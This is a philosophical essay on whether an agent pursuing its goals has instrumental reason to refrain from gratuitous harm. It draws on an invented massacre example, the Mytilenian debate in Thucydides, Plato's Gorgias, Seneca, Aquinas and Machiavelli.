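# Whether an agent pursuing its goals has reason to restrain its harmful impulses

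## What an instrumental reason is, and when harm is gratuitous

Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Nearly everyone accepts it as part of acting rationally. Someone who wants to cross a river but will use neither the bridge nor the boat, for example, is clearly making a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how much follows from it, and in particular about whether it gives an agent with power over others a reason for restraint. Restraint here means not doing a harm that one has the power and some inclination to do. Athenians debated whether to show such restraint in 427 BC, and since 2008 writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether machines would have a reason to show it.

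In an invented example, a city has put down a revolt in a town of 5,000 people that it rules. The city's council says it wants only security, by which it means ten years without another revolt. It can pardon the rebels, execute their twenty leaders, or kill everyone in the town. The chance of ten quiet years is 70 per cent after a pardon and 90 per cent after executing the leaders. The council has to work out whether killing the other 4,980 people would raise the chance further, and what follows if it would not.

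### Ends, means and two senses of "rational"

An end is what an agent is trying to bring about. It is a final end if the agent wants it for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Security is probably not a final end for the council, whose members want a quiet province so that they can stay alive and collect taxes. It is their stated end, but a stated end may not be the one that motivates the agent, even if nobody is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on justification and explanation gives the example of a vain person who picks a certain shop because it has a mirror, and never notices that this is why. A council could likewise act out of vengeance without noticing.

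Philosophers use "means" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything an agent does that may help bring about the end. The act may cause the end, be part of it (as playing one measure is part of playing the sonata), or prevent something that would have interfered with it. Executing the leaders is a means of the preventive kind, because it stops them from organising anything. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve an end. Kiesewetter and Gertken's *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* contrasts it with a final reason, which does not depend on the act being a means to anything else.

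The word "rational" can refer to what an agent has reason to do or to whether the agent's intentions and beliefs fit together. Suppose a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his attitudes fit together perfectly, but it still seems wrong to conclude that he ought to press it.

Coherence also doesn't require an agent to intend every means it believes necessary to its ends. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill a rival. According to John Broome and others, he can be coherent by forming the intention to kill, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising the belief. A council convinced that only a massacre will bring security would therefore be just as coherent if it settled for less security as if it massacred the town.

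### Where the reasons come from

On a desire-based theory, all of an agent's reasons derive from what it wants, while on a value-based theory, some ends are worth having or avoiding whatever the agent wants. The madman ought to press the button if the first theory is right, but presumably not if the second is.

People often call the desire-based view Humean, though it is doubtful that Hume held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) entry on internal and external reasons sets out a version in which someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires, and that desire is the source of the reason. Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* begins with a similar idea, as one reading of the sentence "A has a reason to act" that makes it false if the act would further none of A's motives.

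This view faces what the same entry calls the Central Problem. Most people believe that some acts, such as Hitler's ordering of genocide, are wrong whatever the agent desires. Many also believe that an act is wrong only if there is a reason not to do it. These two beliefs conflict with the view that reasons depend on desires, because a killer might have no desire that stopping would serve. Many philosophers therefore reject the view that reasons depend on desires. Philippa Foot rejected the second belief, which allows an act to be wrong even when the agent has no reason to avoid it. J. L. Mackie rejected the first.

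Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, separates two claims that are usually held together. "Pure instrumentalism" is the claim that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means. The other claim is that reasons ultimately start from desires. One can hold the first without the second, and Hubin thinks that Kant did. Whether instrumental rationality *alone* restrains the council is a question about the first claim only. If the townspeople's lives have a value that does not depend on what the council wants, then the council has a reason to spare them, but that reason does not come from its pursuit of security. On a desire-based theory, the council has a reason to spare them only if its own wants provide one.

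An end can include unstated limits on how it is achieved, though. Hubin imagines someone who badly wants the respect of an estranged brother and is offered brain surgery that would make the brother feel it. The natural reply is "not that way", because the person wanted respect he had earned. A council might likewise want security without a massacre. It would then have a reason for restraint, but only because restraint was already part of the end. To avoid building the answer into the question, we have to take the end as the council stated it, which is ten quiet years, however it gets them.

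### Superfluous means

Suppose a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve the patient's pain. The doctor could add Drug 2, which would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that relieves the pain. Drug 2 would then be part of what causes the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it. If there were some reason, a low enough cost would not outweigh it. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality points out, any cost is enough to decide against giving the second drug, however low it is.

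Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, is not quite convinced by this style of argument. Eden Lin had applied it to a button that would bring about an end that is coming about anyway, and would also give whoever pressed it a mild electric shock. Lin concluded that there is no reason to press. Bedke answers that the end might give equal reason to press and not to press, since it arrives either way, and that the shock then breaks the tie in favour of not pressing. The difference hardly matters for the council, because on both accounts the end favours adding the superfluous act no more than leaving it out.

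The council deals in chances where the doctor dealt in certainties. On the view that Elson (2019) calls probabilism about promotion, to promote an outcome simply is to raise its probability, as buying more raffle tickets raises the chance of winning the bike. That gives a test. A harm is gratuitous when the chance of achieving the stated end is the same with it and without it. Writing S for ten quiet years, the deaths of the other 4,980 are gratuitous if

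Pr(S | execute the leaders and kill the rest) = Pr(S | execute the leaders),

so if the massacre, too, yields 90 per cent.

To tell whether a harm serves an end, we must compare the policy with the same policy minus that harm. Compared with a pardon, the massacre seems to raise the chance of security by twenty points, but twenty executions alone raise it just as much. Bedke's measure of reasons shows the danger of using a different comparison. It counts an act as a means if it makes the end likelier than the worst available act would, and multiplies the weight of the end by that difference to get the weight of the reason. If security has a weight of 100, the pardon scores 0 because it is the worst option for security, while the executions and the massacre each score 100 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 20. The measure ranks whole options, so it doesn't identify which deaths made security likelier.

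One should also build up from the least harmful policy, much as Drug 1 is fixed first in the doctor's case. Suppose killing only the followers would also yield 90 per cent. Then killing either group adds nothing once the other is dead, but sparing both would lower the figure by twenty points.

The strength of an instrumental reason depends on how much an act raises the chance of achieving the goal, even when another act is more likely to be what achieves it. Bedke imagines a nuclear warhead in flight and one interceptor already on its way, with a 0.5 chance of stopping it. A second interceptor would raise the chance to 0.75, and an electromagnetic pulse would raise it to 0.7. The second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance of being what stops the warhead, because it can do so only if the first one misses, while the pulse has a 0.4 chance. Anyone who wants to stop the warhead should still fire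 the second interceptor. By the same logic, a massacre could be what keeps a town quiet and still be gratuitous, because the town was just as likely to stay quiet without it.

This standard is strict, so much terrible harm does not count as gratuitous. If killing everyone raised the agent's security to 91 per cent, the 4,980 extra deaths would add only one percentage point, but they would still be instrumental harm, which an agent does because it helps to achieve a further end. Aquinas would have condemned the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes him as holding that even self-defence becomes unlawful when the violence is out of proportion to the end. But proportion requires something to weigh against the end, and an agent that wants only security has nothing else to weigh. Such an agent has a reason for the massacre as long as it adds any security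 at all.

### No reason for a harm, and a reason against it

Suppose now that the massacre does nothing to advance the council's goals. The council then has no instrumental reason to kill the 4,980, but it does not follow that it has one to spare them. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, describes the familiar picture of a balance with two pans, one for the reasons to do something and one for the reasons not to. Emptying the first pan adds nothing to the second. Kiesewetter and Gertken discuss "perfectly neutral acts", for which there are no reasons either way, and suggest touching one's own nose as an example. A gratuitous massacre is also neutral in this sense for an agent that wants only security and loses nothing by killing.

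Some would deny that the council has even as much reason to carry out the massacre as the execution. Kiesewetter and Gertken describe a president with a mild headache who could end it by taking a pill, or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Mark Schroeder's approach implies that the president has a reason to launch the missile, but one so badly outweighed that it is odd to mention. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that this sounds just as wrong even when we make clear that the reason may be negligible. They propose that an end gives a reason to take *some* means to it, but not a reason to take each one. They may well be right about the president. But the intuition draws on how much the missile destroys, including the president, whereas the council's case is hard because nobody has yet shown that the council would lose anything it cares about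 by choosing the massacre.

A tie between two options also doesn't oblige an agent to avoid the more harmful one. Buridan's ass starved between two equally good piles of hay, when it could have eaten either. Likewise, if the massacre serves the council's goals as well as the alternative does, the council has no instrumental reason not to pick it.

An agent has an instrumental reason not to harm someone only if the harm would make it lose something it wants. A council that massacres a town loses the townspeople's taxes, and its soldiers can't guard the border while they are busy killing. If the news drove other towns to revolt, the council would also be less secure. When the harm is gratuitous, even a tiny loss is reason enough to refrain, as with Lin's mild shock, because no benefit outweighs it. Jonathan Way points out that any intention takes up mental resources, because a person who intends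 something keeps track of progress and stays ready to act. Perhaps, then, an agent always loses something by deliberately doing harm. But this gives victims little protection, because restraint takes effort too, and killing a whole town may be less trouble than finding out who led the revolt.

Bentham held that all punishment is in itself an evil, so there is always something to be said against it. Hubin points out that this does not follow from means-end reasoning alone. Bentham also needed a theory on which pain is always bad, and a retributivist who thinks that the guilty ought to suffer can reject that theory and still be good at choosing means. Bedke uses the term "anti-end" for something that one has ultimate reason against bringing about, which is what the council lacks. An agent that counts the deaths of innocents among its anti-ends has a reason to spare the town apart from any concern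 about taxes. Instrumental rationality can carry that reason over to the choice of policy, but it cannot create the reason.

### Telling three kinds of harm apart

The test for gratuitous harm depends only on the stated end, so it doesn't explain why anyone would cause such harm. A dentist who believes she can't pull a tooth without causing pain has to intend to use her instruments, because otherwise the tooth won't come out. She doesn't have to intend the pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because she can expect the tooth to come out whether she intends the pain or not. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on double effect, a dentist probes a sore jaw and asks the patient where it hurts. She may regret the pain just as much, but she is using it, because she would learn nothing without it.

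The first dentist does by-product harm, which results from pursuing something else and is neither wanted nor used as a means. The second does instrumental harm, which is used as a means. A third, who liked hurting people, would be doing terminal harm, which is wanted for its own sake. The council could do all three kinds of harm in the town. If it seized the grain to feed a garrison and the townspeople starved, their hunger would be by-product harm, because it protects nobody. Killing the leaders so that they cannot organise again would be instrumental harm. Killing the townspeople because it wants them dead would be terminal harm.

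Harm is instrumental if the agent would fail when everything went as planned except that the victims came through unhurt. It is a by-product if the agent would still succeed. An execution fails if the leaders survive, whereas the garrison eats just as well if the townspeople find other food. The distinction can blur when it is hard to tell whether the council needs the leaders dead or only gone. Observers are poor judges of this. Joshua Knobe's research found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result.

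It is safer to offer the agent a harmless means that works equally well and takes the same effort and resources. An agent that uses harm only as a means has no reason to refuse. For example, a council that is as willing to exile the leaders as to kill them wanted only to be rid of them. An agent that wants the harm itself refuses, because the harmless means leaves out something it wanted. An agent that is indifferent to the harm does not care which means it uses.

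Suppose again that security is worth 100, and that a massacre and a harmless garrison each provide 90 per cent of it at a cost of 10, leaving 80 either way. If the garrison's cost rises to 11, the indifferent council kills the town to save 1. A council that counts the deaths as a gain of 5 gets 85 from the massacre, and will choose the garrison only if it costs less than 5. One that counts them as a loss of 30 gets 50, and will accept up to 30 in extra cost to avoid them. Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee harm as a side effect must accept some added risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. The indifferent council will give up nothing, and neither will an agent that uses harm as a means and does not mind it. The extra cost an agent will accept to avoid a harm therefore shows how much it minds the harm, but not what role the harm plays in its plan.

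When an agent chooses a harmful means over an equally easy harmless one, its choice is good evidence that it wants the harm for its own sake only if both means serve its other goals equally well. A council that massacres a town instead of garrisoning it may enjoy killing, but it may also doubt that a garrison would hold, or want neighbouring towns to hear about the massacre.

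## Athens and Rome: the first arguments that killing must serve an end

In 427 BC the Athenian assembly faced much the same choice as the council. Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, had revolted against Athens during its long war with Sparta and lost. The Athenians were furious because Mytilene had been a privileged ally that kept its own warships, and because a Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to help it. Thucydides, in *The Mitylenian Debate*, reports that they voted to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship to tell their general Paches to do it at once. They had already executed Salaethus, a Spartan who had helped lead the revolt, even though he offered to get the Peloponnesians to lift their siege of Plataea, an Athenian ally.

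By the next day many Athenians thought the decree horribly cruel, so the assembly met again. Cleon, who had proposed the decree, defended it against Diodotus, who appears nowhere else in the historical record. Thucydides gives both speeches in his own prose, and they may be as much his work as the speakers'.

### Cleon and Diodotus on what a massacre would achieve

Cleon told the assembly that its empire was a despotism, and that its subjects obeyed because Athens was strong, not out of loyalty. If a city could win its freedom by revolting and lose nothing very terrible by failing, he argued, every ally would revolt on the slightest pretext. Killing the Mytilenians would teach the others that the penalty for rebellion was death. He also thought that they all deserved it, even the common people, who could have come over to Athens but had joined the rich in attacking it. And he thought it dangerous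 to let them live. People who wrong a neighbour without cause try to finish him off, he said, because they fear what he will do if he survives. Cleon was describing what the Mytilenians would have done to a defeated Athens, but he expected them to remain just as hostile if Athens spared them.

He also wanted the killing done before the Athenians' anger wore off. That is a strange concern if the point was deterrence, since a massacre a month later would frighten other cities just as much.

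Diodotus said he would advise killing the Mytilenians, however guilty they were, only if it was useful to Athens, and would advise mercy only for the same reason. He doubted that the death penalty deterred anyone. Cities had extended it to more and more crimes, he argued, and people still committed them, because poverty, pride, greed and above all hope drive people to take risks whatever the penalty. He added that no city had ever revolted without believing that it would win.

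He then argued that the massacre would harm Athens. At present, a rebel city that saw it could not win would come to terms while it could still repay Athens's expenses and go on paying tribute. If surrender meant death, rebels would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege and capture a ruined town that yielded no revenue. The common people were Athens's friends in every allied city, and at Mytilene they had handed over the town as soon as they got weapons. If Athens killed them along with the rich, the common people would side with the rich from the start of the next revolt.

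To illustrate the surrender argument, suppose that death is worth −100 to a besieged city, rescue by an ally is worth 0, and the chance of rescue is 20 per cent. If the city faces death whenever it surrenders, surrendering now is worth −100. Holding out is worth 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −80, so the city fights on. If the penalty for early surrender is only 20, the city surrenders. In general, a city that puts its chance of rescue at *p* does better to surrender early if the penalty is below 100 × (1 − *p*), or 80 in this example.

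The argument depends on the penalty for surrendering late being harsher than the penalty for surrendering early, so it doesn't support being mild to everyone. Suppose Athens imposed a penalty of 20 however long a city resisted. Holding out would then be worth 0.8 × (−20) = −16, which is better than −20, so the city would wait to see whether help came unless the siege itself was miserable enough to make up the difference. Diodotus gave Athens a reason to spare those who surrender early, but the same reasoning is compatible with slaughtering those who don't.

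Cleon can apply the same arithmetic to a city's earlier decision about whether to revolt. Suppose the city values freedom at 50 and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the penalty for failure is death, revolting is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 100 = −55, and the city stays quiet. If the penalty is only 20, revolting is worth 15 − 14 = 1, and it revolts. Diodotus answers that rebels never put their chances as low as 30 per cent. A city that is 90 per cent sure of winning values revolt at 35 if the penalty is death and at 43 if it is mild, so it revolts either way.

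Diodotus's argument therefore works only if rebels are overconfident when they revolt and fairly realistic once they are under siege. That could be true, because a besieged city can count its grain. Ober and Perry (2014) argue in *Thucydides as a Prospect Theorist* that Thucydides understood the principles behind prospect theory, the modern account of how people misjudge risk. For example, people give small chances too much weight and gamble too readily when they are likely to lose. This helps Diodotus explain why cities revolt, but it weakens his claim about surrender, because a besieged city is likely to lose and may gamble on rescue. Still, the city in the example would prefer holding out to paying 20 only if it put its chance of rescue above 80 per cent, so it could overestimate that chance considerably and still surrender.

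### How well the argument from interest held up

Cleon and Diodotus disagreed about whether the massacre would in fact make Athens's empire more secure, and neither had much evidence. If Cleon was right, the massacre would have been instrumental harm. Diodotus thought killing the common people would make the empire less secure, in which case the killing would have been worse than gratuitous.

Diodotus certainly flattered the common people of Mytilene. Thucydides reports earlier in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* that once their rulers armed them, they stopped obeying their officers and demanded that the authorities bring out the food and share it, or else they would make their own terms with Athens. The government could not stop them and surrendered first. *How to address the athenian assembly* concludes that the revolt was probably the work of the wealthier citizens, which supports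 Diodotus, but hunger explains the surrender at least as well as friendship for Athens does. His argument doesn't depend on that friendship, because hungry people have a reason to open the gates only if they expect to live.

Four years later Athens made the threat that Cleon had wanted. Thucydides records that when the town of Scione revolted, the Athenians immediately voted, again on Cleon's motion, to destroy it and put its citizens to death. According to The Historian's Hut's *The Massacre of Scione During the Peloponnesian War Truce* (2019), the siege lasted until 421 BC, when the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children. Diodotus could have pointed out that the condemned town held out for about two years, and Cleon could have replied that it would never have revolted if Athens had made an example of Mytilene. One siege can't show which of them was right, particularly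 as the people of Scione were also hoping for help from Sparta.

Diodotus probably did not care only about Athens's interests. Orwin (1984), in *The Just and the Advantageous in Thucydides*, argues that it is misleading to say that Diodotus argues merely from interest, and that on a deeper level it is also misleading to say that he argues from justice. In the speech Thucydides gives him, Diodotus also calls killing the common people a crime against Athens's benefactors, and complains that in Athens even the best adviser has to lie to be believed. Security may have been only his stated end, chosen because it was the one an angry assembly would accept.

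Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first, and its crew ate while they rowed and slept in turns. The men on the first ship were in no hurry to deliver such an order, and Paches had just read the decree when the second ship arrived.

That saved most of the Mytilenians, but on Cleon's motion Athens executed the prisoners whom Paches had sent as ringleaders, "rather more than a thousand" of them. Diodotus had proposed only to try them calmly, and the conference paper *The dikê of Diodotus* finds something sinister in his invitation to judge them at leisure. An argument from interest protects people only while they are useful, and his gave Athens little reason to keep the prisoners alive. They were not its friends, they had not surrendered early, and the land would bring in money without them. Athens divided the conquered part of the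 island into 3,000 plots, kept 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenian citizens. The Lesbians were still useful as farmers, and they went on working the citizens' land at a yearly rent of two minae a plot.

### What a tyrant wishes

Diodotus asked what Athens would gain from one massacre. Plato, writing some decades later, has Socrates argue that nobody wishes to kill except for the sake of some gain. Greeks who were not philosophers shared the underlying idea. In *The Greeks and the Rational*, Ober (2022) argues that Greeks of the fifth and fourth centuries BC developed a theory of how people choose means to ends. He finds a short version in Xenophon, whose Socrates says that people choose, from what is available, whatever they think most advantageous to themselves. Ober adds that Plato's Socrates also expects a truly rational person to know what is good. The argument about tyrants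 in Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) begins with the idea that people choose what they think advantageous and ends with this stronger requirement.

Polus, a young admirer of the orator Gorgias, thinks orators have enormous power because, like despots, they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do almost nothing that they wish, even though they do whatever they think best.

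Polus has to agree that power is good for the person who has it, and that doing what one thinks best without intelligence is not. Socrates then asks him about a patient who takes painful medicine. The patient wishes to be healthy, not to take the medicine, just as a merchant who risks a sea voyage wishes to be rich. So people who do something for the sake of something else wish for that other thing, not for the act. Socrates divides everything into what is good (wisdom, health and wealth), what is bad (their opposites) and what is neither (walking, sailing, sticks and stones). Polus agrees that people do neutral things for the sake of good ones, and that they kill, banish and confiscate because they think they will be better off for it. Nobody, then, wishes to slaughter people "as an act in itself", but only if it is beneficial. If a despot kills someone for his own benefit but is in fact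 worse off, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wished, so his freedom to kill is not great power.

By this reasoning, if Diodotus was right about the consequences, the Athenians who voted for the first decree were about to do something they did not wish to do. So far, Socrates has given the despot good reason to find out whether a killing will benefit him, but no reason to think that it won't.

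Socrates also says nothing about a despot who kills because he likes killing. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, takes the argument to cover only acts that people do for the sake of something else, and thinks this is fair because the despots Polus has in mind kill for profit. On that reading, the argument doesn't cover an agent who does harm for its own sake. Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, allow that the good end may lie in the act itself. The argument then covers a despot who likes killing, but only if he sees something good in it, and we have to ask whether it matters that he is wrong about that.

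The answer depends on what "everyone wishes the good" means. Wolfsdorf gives the example of John, who wants to marry an heiress and falsely believes that Mary is one. Most people would say that he wants to marry Mary. The philosopher Terry Penner's interpretation of Socrates implies that he doesn't, because marrying her won't bring him the happiness he really wants. Penner compares this to how parents want what is best for their children, not merely what they think is best.

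The claim that everyone wishes for what *seems* good to them is believable, though some philosophers deny it. But it gives a despot who thinks revenge is good no reason for restraint, since he gets what he wishes by taking revenge. If everyone instead wishes for what *is* good, the despot may fail to get what he wishes, but only if a value-based theory is right. Kevin McTighe accused Socrates of shifting from what seems good to what is good, and concluded that Socrates meant the argument only to trip up Polus. Wolfsdorf, more charitably, thinks Socrates borrows the common list of goods to keep the argument short, without believing that everything on it, such as wealth, is always good.

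Brown and Shaw try to save the argument by treating a wish as what someone would want after thinking it over and making their desires consistent. People already talk this way when they tell a friend who is insulting an old colleague that he doesn't really think that. A man who banishes someone out of revenge would admit on reflection that he wants above all to live well, and if revenge gets in the way of that, he has failed by his own standards. This is the most attractive version of the argument because it starts from the despot's own desires. But to conclude that despots don't wish to kill unjustly, Socrates must assume that everyone who reflects will come to value justice. Brown and Shaw admit that he bases this on only the people he has questioned. The madman who wanted a nuclear war had consistent attitudes, and it is hard to see why a despot could not have them too.

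Polus asks whether Socrates wouldn't envy a man who could kill as he pleased. Socrates tells him to imagine someone in a crowded market with a dagger under his arm, who boasts that he can kill anyone there if he thinks fit. Polus agrees that this is not great power, since such a man can't avoid punishment. This reason for restraint is purely instrumental and applies only to people who will get caught.

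Polus soon offers Archelaus as a counterexample. Archelaus, the son of a slave woman, had no right to the throne of Macedonia. He invited his uncle and his cousin to dinner, got them drunk, drove them away by night and murdered them. He then drowned his half-brother, a boy of about seven and the rightful heir, in a well, and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. All three killings were instrumental harm, and they won Archelaus the throne, which he held from 413 BC until his death in 399. Polus suspects that many Athenians would gladly change places with him.

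Socrates replies that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust, whether or not anyone punishes him, and that it is worse to do wrong than to suffer it. He gets Polus to concede that doing wrong is "fouler" than suffering it, and that whatever is fouler must be either more painful or more evil. Doing wrong is clearly not more painful, so it must be more evil, and nobody would choose the greater evil. Polus gives in too easily, because a murder can be foul for what it does to the victim, or for how it strikes everyone else, without being bad for the murderer. If Socrates is right about Archelaus, it is because injustice harms whoever commits it, however well it serves his other ends. Nobody could have found that reason to spare the boy by knowing only what Archelaus wanted and how he could get it.

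### Seneca on killing without anger

Diodotus had called haste and passion the two things most opposed to good counsel. Seneca, the Stoic philosopher who taught the emperor Nero, made a stronger claim, that anger is never needed for anything worth doing. His essay *On Anger*, which John Basore translated in *Seneca's Essays Volume I* (1928), describes anger as a desire to punish. A man who punishes only because it is right is not angry in Seneca's sense, so an angry man wants harm for its own sake, even if he has a good excuse for it.

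Seneca's opponents thought that controlled anger was useful. He attributes to Aristotle the view that no battle can be won without anger, though it should serve as a common soldier and not as the general. Seneca replies that a feeling that obeys reason isn't anger, because anger is wilful by nature, and that a feeling that doesn't obey is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat. He adds that reason can't depend on anger for strength and still keep it in check, because the weaker of two things does not control the stronger.

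The first half of the dilemma seems to depend on Seneca's definition of anger, since someone who gets angry and then stops when told to would ordinarily count as angry. His examples support his case better. A hunter kills wild animals without being angry with them, and skill protects a gladiator where anger would get him killed. The Roman general Fabius must have longed to attack Hannibal, but he put off battle until Rome had recovered. Anger may also fade after the first two or three victims, so that others who deserve the same punishment escape it. These reasons would all appeal to a ruler who cared only about success, but Seneca picked the examples, and they hardly prove that anger never helps.

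His best example is Gnaeus Piso, a Roman commander he remembered. When a soldier came back from leave without his comrade, Piso, in a rage, ordered his execution for murder. The man was already offering his neck to the sword when the missing comrade turned up. The centurion stopped the execution and took both men back to Piso amid a cheering crowd. Piso had all three killed: the first soldier because he had already been condemned, the comrade for causing the condemnation, and the centurion for disobeying orders. The only stated purpose of the execution was to punish a murder, so anyone pursuing that purpose would have stopped when the comrade turned up alive.

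But Seneca's calm ruler kills people too. In the next chapter he writes that reason, if it has to, "silently and quietly wipes out whole families root and branch", including the wives and children, and pulls down their houses. He compares executing criminals to putting down mad dogs and diseased sheep, and to the Roman practice of drowning weak or deformed babies. A ruler without anger would have spared Piso's three victims, but if he had agreed with Cleon about deterrence, nothing in Seneca's argument would have made him spare the common people of Mytilene. Archelaus seems to have planned his murders calmly, so giving up anger would not have stopped him.

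Seneca limits punishment according to its purpose. He thinks it should reform offenders, remove those beyond reform, or deter others, and that it should be concerned only with the future, since the past can't be changed. A ruler, like a doctor, should try mild remedies first. Seneca also appeals to the ruler's own safety, and he is much less willing to rely on fear than Machiavelli would later be. He detests the line "Let them hate if only they fear", partly because people who hate a ruler will one day plot against him and overpower him. He thinks Caligula's mad boasting encouraged the conspirators who killed him.

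### Cruelty and savagery

Seneca wrote *On Mercy* for Nero in AD 55 or 56, when the emperor was still in his teens. Barrozo's *Punishing Cruelly* (2007) describes it as the first fairly systematic treatment of cruelty in punishment. One of Seneca's definitions of mercy is holding the mind back from vengeance when it has the power to take it. He distinguishes mercy from pity, which he treats as a disorder of weak minds that can't bear the sight of suffering and don't ask what caused it. His wise man will rescue the shipwrecked and free the prisoner, but with a calm face. Diodotus also set pity aside, but he appealed only to Athens's advantage, whereas Seneca's wise man is merciful without pity because he believes he was born to help others.

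Seneca describes cruelty, the opposite of mercy, as a kind of obstinacy in exacting punishment. He considers the objection that this definition leaves out people who kill strangers for the sake of killing, not to rob them, like the mythical Procrustes, or pirates who flog their captives and burn them alive. Seneca accepts that these people aren't cruel by his definition, because they aren't punishing anyone. He calls them savage, or mad, because they take pleasure in the torture itself. Cruel people have a reason to punish but do it without moderation. His example is Phalaris, a Sicilian tyrant who was said to have tortured guilty men with extreme barbarity.

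Savagery in this sense is terminal harm. Cruelty is close to gratuitous harm, but either can occur without the other. Barrozo takes Seneca to mean that a cruel punishment exceeds the limits of natural law, and a punishment can do that and still serve its purpose. If torturing Phalaris's prisoners had frightened other criminals into obedience, it would have been both cruel and useful. A fair sentence that deterred, reformed and restrained nobody would be gratuitous without being cruel, at least if the judge wanted only to prevent crime. So when Seneca tells Nero not to be cruel, he is asking him to do more than avoid harm that serves no purpose.

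Thomas Aquinas adopted the distinction between cruelty and savagery in the thirteenth century, in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 159. Cruelty*). He connects the word "cruelty" with the Latin for rawness, contrasting the bitterness of raw food with clemency's sweetness of soul. A cruel person considers the offender's fault but punishes it too harshly. The excess is an injustice, while the cruelty is the hardness of heart that makes someone ready to increase the punishment. A savage person ignores the victim's fault and considers only the pleasure of torturing him. Barrozo credits Aquinas with the idea that cruelty means enjoying another's suffering, but in this passage Aquinas, like Seneca, classes that enjoyment as savagery.

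Aquinas also ranks the two vices differently. Cruelty is a human wickedness, opposed to clemency, a human virtue. Savagery is bestial, a term he takes from Aristotle, and comes from bad habits or a corrupt nature. Its opposite is a virtue beyond the ordinary human kind, which Aristotle called heroic or godlike.

The comparison with beasts is odd because Aquinas says that wild animals attack people to eat them, so the animal, unlike the torturer, uses harm as a means. But neither cares whether the victim has done anything wrong, and neither did Archelaus. He wasn't punishing the boy in the well, so he was not cruel in Aquinas's sense. As far as Polus's story goes, he took no pleasure in the drowning, so he was not savage either. He killed a child who was in his way, which Aquinas would have called murder, but neither of the vices that Aquinas and Seneca distinguished describes it.

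## Machiavelli and Hobbes: cruelty judged by security, 1513-1651

Niccolò Machiavelli served the Florentine republic as an official and envoy until 1512, when the Medici family retook the city and dismissed him. The new government soon imprisoned and tortured him on suspicion of plotting. In 1513 he wrote *The Prince*, a book of advice for rulers, especially those who have just acquired a state and want to keep it. One chapter deals with men who, like Archelaus, won power by crime, and Machiavelli judges their cruelty mainly by whether it made them secure. More than a century later, Thomas Hobbes judged revenge by the good it would do in future, and concluded that reason forbids revenge that does none.

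### Cruelty well and badly used

Machiavelli asks why some cruel rulers live safely for years while others lose their states even in peacetime. His ancient example is Agathocles, a potter's son who rose through the army to a high command in Syracuse. Agathocles called the people and the senate together as if to discuss public business. At a signal, his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens. He then ruled without civil strife, held out against a Carthaginian siege and invaded Africa.

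Machiavelli, apologising for the word "well", explains that Agathocles used cruelty well. A ruler does so if he needs cruelty to make himself secure, commits it all at once, and then stops and benefits his subjects as much as he can. He uses it badly if it starts small and grows.

The need for security determines whom the ruler kills. Oliverotto da Fermo, Machiavelli's modern example, invited the uncle who had raised him and the leading citizens of Fermo to a banquet, led them into a private room and had soldiers kill them. Machiavelli explains that Oliverotto was then safe in the city because everyone who could have hurt him was dead. The council that executed twenty rebel leaders used the same preventive method.

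Speed matters partly because people resent injuries less when they come together, and partly because it lets the survivors stop being afraid. Machiavelli says a ruler who keeps returning to cruelty must always have a knife in his hand, because his subjects can't depend on him and so he can't depend on them. They lack assurance, the credible promise that those who comply will not be harmed. Each new execution may remove an enemy, but continued killing gives everyone else a reason to plot against him. Suppose a subject thinks that joining a plot carries a 40 per cent risk of death. If the killing has stopped and he puts the risk of staying loyal at 2 per cent, he is safer staying loyal. If the killing continues and he thinks he has an even chance of being next, he is safer plotting.

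Machiavelli wants the benefits to come slowly, so that people enjoy them more. He also wants them to start before the ruler is in trouble, because people think a ruler who grants favours in a crisis has no choice, and they don't thank him.

These conditions exclude gratuitous harm, at least if the ruler can tell who is dangerous. But doing everything at once makes it harder to tell. Suppose a new ruler is unsure about a hundred citizens, five of whom will eventually plot against him. If he could wait, he would need to kill only the five. If he has only one morning, he must either leave the five alive or kill all hundred, including ninety-five who were no threat. Limiting how long the killing lasts can therefore increase the number of deaths. It also doesn't rule out large massacres, since the council could kill a town of 5,000 in a day.

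Machiavelli gives only two examples and thinks they are enough for anyone forced to imitate them. Neither fits his argument perfectly. He writes that Agathocles committed countless atrocities, which suggests that the cruelty was not confined to one morning. Oliverotto lasted a year before Cesare Borgia, the son of Pope Alexander VI, tricked him into a meeting at Sinigaglia and had him strangled. Machiavelli thinks Oliverotto would otherwise have been hard to overthrow. He may be right, but killing opponents in Fermo did not protect Oliverotto from a rival outside it.

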